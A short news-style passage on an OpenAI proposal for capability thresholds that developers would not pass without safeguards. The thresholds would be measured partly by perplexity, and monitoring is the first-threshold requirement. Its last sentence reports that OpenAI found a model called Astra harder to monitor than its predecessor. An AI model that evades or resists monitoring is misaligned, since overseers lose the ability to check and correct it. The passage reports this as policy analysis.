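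Shared standards would make it harder for one company to change its own thresholds. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a series of capability thresholds that no developer should pass without demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It suggested measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text and which OpenAI calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures general ability, so it would not show whether a model can help make a weapon. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models, and OpenAI had already found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.
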